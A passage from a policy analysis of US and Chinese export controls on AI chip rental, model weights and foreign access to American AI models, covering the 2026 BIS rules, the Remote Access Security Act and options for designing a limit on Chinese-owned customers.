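The same document deleted 4E091, the entry for the weights of the most advanced private models.

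The two halves of the rule treat Chinese ownership in opposite ways. On November 18, an American developer still formally needed a license to send such weights to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary, and its foreign parent counted against approval. On November 19, that requirement was gone, but anyone supplying the same subsidiary with 1,000 H100s in a foreign data center needed a license because of its Chinese parent.

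This nearly reverses the January 2025 approach, in which BIS controlled finished models and mostly just warned cloud companies about renting out the chips to train them.

Private weights are still subject to the Entity List and the rules on military intelligence and weapons work. BIS could also restrict them with an is-informed letter, which would be much easier to defend than the June order because a file would actually leave the country. Without such a letter, these rules don't normally stop a developer from sending weights to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai.

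The chip rules only partly limit what such a company could do with the weights. A single copy of a large model can run on a few dozen advanced chips or fewer, far below the rental threshold. The company could use the model internally and retrain it, but it would have trouble serving millions of customers. The main safeguard is the developers' interest in keeping their weights private.

### Checking who rents

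In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The proposal would have covered foreign customers of American cloud companies in general, but its main purpose was to gather information. It might also have hindered the resellers that Anthropic caught spreading their requests across several cloud platforms under false names.

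Parts of the 2024 proposal have since returned in rules about chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of certain chips to China requires the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule requires data centers and chip exporters to look into direct and indirect Chinese ownership. It covers foreign operators, which the 2024 proposal largely left out, but it does not place a general duty on AI companies to identify people who buy their models' answers.

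### The dispute over past arrangements

In the November document, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". If BIS maintains that some of those arrangements already needed a license, their operators could face penalties for past conduct even if they get a license by February.

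BIS could argue that US law already required a license to ship advanced chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If a Malaysian operator ordered chips to fill a contract with a Chinese tenant, the chips were arguably for the tenant from the start. The argument is weaker if the operator bought the chips for general use and found the tenant later.

Operators can point to BIS's own opinions. Wiley writes that before November, export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places that could not lawfully receive the chips. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses to supply chips to companies with Chinese parents. It added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using their chips. An operator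 could reasonably have taken this as permission to carry on, though it did not guarantee that every existing contract was lawful.

### Early effects and other objections

BIS said it did not write the rule and that the text and the instruction to issue it came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the 2018 export control act to put the rule into force without first inviting public comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key issues.

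John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

The first effects went well beyond Chinese tenants. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of this business may only be delayed, since suppliers can still apply for licenses.

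The rule also does little about chips already in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The gap includes servers that arrived through other countries, because China counts goods by where they were made. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no license. SemiAnalysis infers from the high average price that many are AI servers, which is plausible, but the trade figures alone don't establish how many.

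SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running their models abroad. Because the rule also covers running models, the developers would still have to stay below the threshold or find a licensed operator. A Chinese company that sells apps abroad could instead buy model outputs from OpenAI or Google in Singapore and not need to rent chips.

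## Late 2026: why there is still no general ban

Since November, many Chinese companies have been unable to rent large numbers of American chips abroad without a license, but they can still pay to use American models. No official seems to have explained publicly why the Trump administration has not banned this, so the likely reasons must be inferred from what officials and companies have said and done about related matters, mostly chips.

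### Possible reasons

Supporters of new legislation usually say that current law gives BIS too little authority. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a statement by an advocacy group, says BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely. BIS itself has not cited a lack of authority as its reason for leaving model access alone. In June it acted as though it had the power, and Kessler later told Congress that BIS still had tools available. But in November BIS based its new rule on the shipment and use of chips abroad, which suggests that it would rather not defend the claim that online use is an export.

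Legal doubt can't fully explain the absence of a ban, because the government has other powers. The Treasury could impose blocking sanctions on Alibaba or Baidu, and OpenAI would then generally need permission to sell to their Singapore subsidiaries. The companies might argue that a model's answers are protected informational materials, but the Treasury has not tested that argument.

The reason officials have given most clearly is that they want to spread American technology. BIS gave this reason in January 2025, when the Biden administration left online use out of its rule on model weights. The Trump administration has a similar aim. Executive Order 14320, from July 2025, set up a program to promote exports of American AI, including models. But a government can want Brazilian companies to use American models and still deny them to Chinese companies. Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick in July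 2026 for tighter export controls and also wanted American AI to become the global standard, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. The aim of spreading American technology therefore better explains why there is no worldwide limit than why there is none on China.

Trade diplomacy would explain why China in particular faces no general ban. The administration suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal and held off blacklisting DeepSeek. In November Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, the Associated Press reported. That month officials were also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that this was a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger Beijing or industry (CNA, *Trump administration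 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

None of these statements is about Chinese use of American models, so the link is an inference. Diplomacy also doesn't always prevent new restrictions. BIS announced its chip rental rule the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

There is less evidence that the sellers' revenue explains the gap. Anthropic said its ownership rule cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, so the business is valuable, but OpenAI and Google have not published figures. Suppliers sometimes fight restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia at a Senate hearing in December of spending $5 million on lobbying against his earlier chip bill. OpenAI and Google are not publicly known to have run a similar campaign to keep their Chinese-owned customers.

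Finally, it is hard to check who a user is. Anthropic cited this as its reason for shutting down Fable 5 for everyone in June, but the government has not cited it as a reason for having no ban. The problem is serious with individual subscribers but did not arise with the subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which bought access under their own names.

Legal doubt and diplomacy are probably the main reasons there is still no general ban, although the evidence for diplomacy is circumstantial. Another explanation is that Washington has spent most of its effort on chips, which are also the subject of most of the bills before Congress.

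### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 two days later, according to Open States, a website that tracks legislation. The full House passed it on January 12, 2026.

The 2018 export control act lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill would add remote access to that list. In U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the text that the House passed, remote access has four elements:

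- a foreign person gets access to an item;
- the item is under US jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy.

This plainly covers chip rental, including rental inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that data centers in the United States provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The center thinks most of this is ByteDance, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000. A data center in Malaysia would need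 a license to provide ByteDance with about 333 such chips, and the central estimate is about 180 times that number.

The bill probably also covers access to models. An "item" in export law can be software or technology as well as a chip, and the bill does not require the item to be on the Commerce Control List. A customer in Shanghai who sends questions to an OpenAI model is using software on a distant server over the internet. BIS's old opinions would not exempt the sale, because they found only that such access is not an export, and the bill would regulate remote access separately from exports.

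OpenAI could reply that its customers have access to a service, not to the model, because they never see the weights or the code. The bill's history gives this argument a little support. An earlier version, which the House passed in the previous U.S. Congress, covered access "to use the functions of the item", which describes an API customer better than the current wording does. But that version applied only to items on the Commerce Control List, where private weights no longer have their own entry. The current text has no such limit, and it still refers to the risk from "the use of the item".

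The bill's supporters talk mostly about chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) describes the problem as foreigners reaching advanced chips through cloud computing. FDD Action mentions both AI and semiconductors among the technologies adversaries could reach. The bill's text is broader than most of the speeches about it, and a court would look first at the text.

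Passing the bill would not ban anything, because Commerce would still have to find a serious risk and then require a license. Commerce would have to keep one committee in each chamber informed about its planned regulations, including their likely economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval.

Commerce could also choose how widely to apply a restriction. "Foreign person" is not limited to Chinese customers, so the department could repeat the June order against a bank in Toronto with a much stronger legal basis. A restriction could also cover the Chinese engineer in California, who is a foreign person using a server elsewhere. A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary would fall outside the definition because it is an American company.

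The bill does not amend section 4817, the first power that Lutnick cited in June. BIS would no longer need that section, because remote access would come under the department's general powers. Sellers would also have more reason to check their customers, because the definition includes negligent access. The bill does not, however, lower the standard for a criminal conviction.

Senators David McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, sponsor a companion bill, S. 3519. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate is not known to have voted on either bill. Lawler has also tried to attach his bill to the annual defense bill, in September 2025 with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* and again in June 2026 with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

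### Other bills

The defense bill may become law with a narrower provision. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding chip measures to it on December 3. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had already agreed to include three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

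The AI OVERWATCH Act also includes language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. As Faisal describes it, this language would not cover a customer who only buys a model's answers. It also would not cover ByteDance's rented chips in the United States. A separate provision requires Commerce to certify, before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, that the exports won't help unauthorized parties gain remote access, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

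The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) presents the bill as a response to chip rental. The bill might also help expose relay platforms that buy models through cloud companies, but reporting would be voluntary, so a company could keep quiet about a profitable customer.

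A Senate bill on distillation, S. 5252, is more relevant to model access. Its long title, quoted in PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)*, refers to foreign adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. A bipartisan group introduced it on August 5, and it too went to the Banking Committee. The title suggests that the bill targets the copying of models, so it probably would not affect a Chinese-owned company that uses one to write shop software. A week later, two senators announced a package of four bills on export controls, foreign espionage and the tracking of China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

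The frontier AI bills of late 2026 are mainly about whether a model is safe to release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the government refused, neither American nor foreign customers would get the model. A regulator might also require limits on foreign sales as a condition of approval, but that is not the bill's main purpose.

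None of these bills appears to forbid American companies outright from selling ordinary AI services to Chinese-owned ones.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing has also considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Its commerce ministry discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in the early summer of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both private models and more open ones.

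The ministry's October 16 draft is narrower. Its list of 23 technologies includes some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It covers placing a restricted model on overseas servers, but not foreign use through websites, apps and APIs, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

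Both governments thus distinguish between handing over a model and answering questions with it. Beijing's reason is probably at least partly commercial, because Chinese developers sell cheap AI services abroad and the ministry wants most AI technology to stay freely exportable. But the Chinese draft is now stricter than American rules on model weights, since BIS deleted its own specific control on them a month later.

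### The case for a general limit

The existing rule against serving Chinese military intelligence depends on what the seller knows. With a general limit on Chinese companies, the government would not have to show that OpenAI knew a customer was working for the army. Such a limit would also address the fear that Beijing could compel an ordinary company to share its access.

Chinese military hackers can, however, run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, where no American company can monitor them. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on some cybersecurity tests. This weakens the case for restricting American models in general, but much less for those well ahead of any Chinese model, which is why McGuire proposed limiting only the most advanced ones.

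Distillation is a second reason for a limit, but Anthropic already refuses Chinese-owned customers and still attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in three months. Supporters can answer that distillers who break a company's terms risk little more than a closed account, while those who break a law could face fines or prison. Those penalties might deter resellers who have staff or money outside China, but they would do less to deter a developer in Hangzhou. A law against distillation itself could threaten the same resellers with them without affecting ordinary customers.

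Consistency is also an issue, since renting chips to a Chinese group can now require a license, while selling it a model's answers generally does not. Rogelberg reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. His statement supports treating chip rental like a chip sale, though he also called remote access a "feature" of past policy.

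Using a model through an API is very different from possessing it, because the customer never receives the weights. The comparison with chips is therefore a good argument for reinstating controls on weights, but a weaker one for restricting access to a model's answers.

### The case against it

Under a ban, American companies would lose some revenue and some knowledge of what Chinese customers do. When a subsidiary buys openly from OpenAI, OpenAI keeps records that it can pass to the U.S. government. According to Rogelberg, the Carnegie Endowment suggested in May that Chinese companies prefer to rent chips in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, American intelligence may also benefit when Chinese companies use models on American servers.

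But records help only if someone examines them in time, and the sellers earn money from the customers they are supposed to watch. Reddie warns that companies acting as gatekeepers have commercial incentives that may not match public objectives. Anthropic gave up this revenue voluntarily and has kept releasing leading models.

A badly drafted ban could also hurt people who pose no danger. The June order cut off foreign researchers and programmers everywhere, and a ban based on Chinese citizenship would cover students in London and engineers in California. A rule about companies would avoid most of this harm, but it would still hurt harmless businesses with Chinese owners.

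A ban might not keep determined users out. ByteDance's engineers reached Claude with VPNs and personal subscriptions, and they could do so again. But a ban would work well against open sales, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would stop serving customers they knew were Chinese-owned. Large Chinese companies with business in the United States might also stop reimbursing subscriptions if that became an export offense. Customers who buy openly would probably leave first, so hidden users would make up a larger share of those who remained.

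Events in June partly tested the argument that restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. Lo (2026) predicted in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that most foreigners who lost American models would switch to "good enough" Chinese ones. He cited Hong Kong bankers whose employers, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, had cut off their use of Claude. But the banks were following Anthropic's terms of use, and Goldman acted in April, well before the government's order.

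By June 27, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched products they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's suspended models (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Sakana had not trained a frontier model itself, and its product, Fugu, coordinates several models. 360 said its tool for finding software flaws rivaled Mythos. Both companies had probably started work before June 12. The shutdown gave them a good moment to advertise, but the launches don't show how many customers they won.

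Kitson names companies that did adopt Chinese models, including Coinbase, Shopify and the start-up Lindy. They adopted them to save money and might have done so without any shutdown.

These reports show that rivals will quickly try to exploit an interruption, and that foreign buyers have alternatives. They don't show a lasting move away from American models. The order lasted 18 days and covered every foreigner, so it is a better argument against a sudden worldwide shutdown than against a limit on Chinese companies. A bank in Toronto might not mind if OpenAI stopped serving Alibaba, though it might worry that it could lose access too.

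The effect would probably be stronger for the Chinese companies themselves. A subsidiary that could no longer buy from OpenAI or Google might well turn to its parent's model, and its spending and feedback would help improve that model. But Alibaba and Baidu are developing their own models anyway, so it is unclear how much difference this would make.

### Ways to design a limit

The government could restrict access based on the customer's location or owners, the model, or how the customer uses it. It could also require sellers to identify their customers without banning any of them.

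| Basis | Existing example | What it would miss | Who else it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | OpenAI's list of supported countries | Subsidiaries in Singapore; people using VPNs | Foreign companies and visitors in China |
| Ownership | Anthropic's rule on Chinese-controlled companies | False accounts and personal subscriptions | Harmless businesses with Chinese owners |
| Capability | The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Distillation of models below the limit | All foreign customers, unless the rule also considers who they are |
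| Use | The rules on weapons and military intelligence | Misuse that the seller doesn't detect | Few ordinary customers, apart from those wrongly suspected |
| Customer checks | Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud companies | Customers with convincing false papers; misuse by customers who pass | Everyone who has to prove their identity |

A rule based on location is the easiest to apply, but it would not stop the Singapore sales that started the argument in July. An ownership rule would stop them, and it fits the worry that Beijing can compel companies to cooperate, since that depends on who controls a company rather than where it is.

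The worry about hacking depends more on the model. A rule limited to the most capable models could exempt ordinary business software, and BIS could combine it with an ownership test so that customers in Toronto kept their access. But officials would have to keep raising the capability threshold as Chinese models improved, because withholding an American model achieves little if Chinese companies can download one with the same abilities for free.

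Rules on how a model may be used address distillation best, and they let a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary write software for its shop. They also leave most of the enforcement to the seller, who has to tell distillation from ordinary programming.

An ownership rule depends on knowing who the customer is, so customer checks would be useful with or without a ban. The government could spare casual users by requiring checks only for accounts above a certain volume. A volume threshold alone would not be enough to catch distillation, because the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each. Sellers would also have to look for links between accounts, and cloud companies would have to do the same for the models they resell.

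Checks without a ban would at least show how many Chinese-owned companies buy American models openly, and how much they use them.
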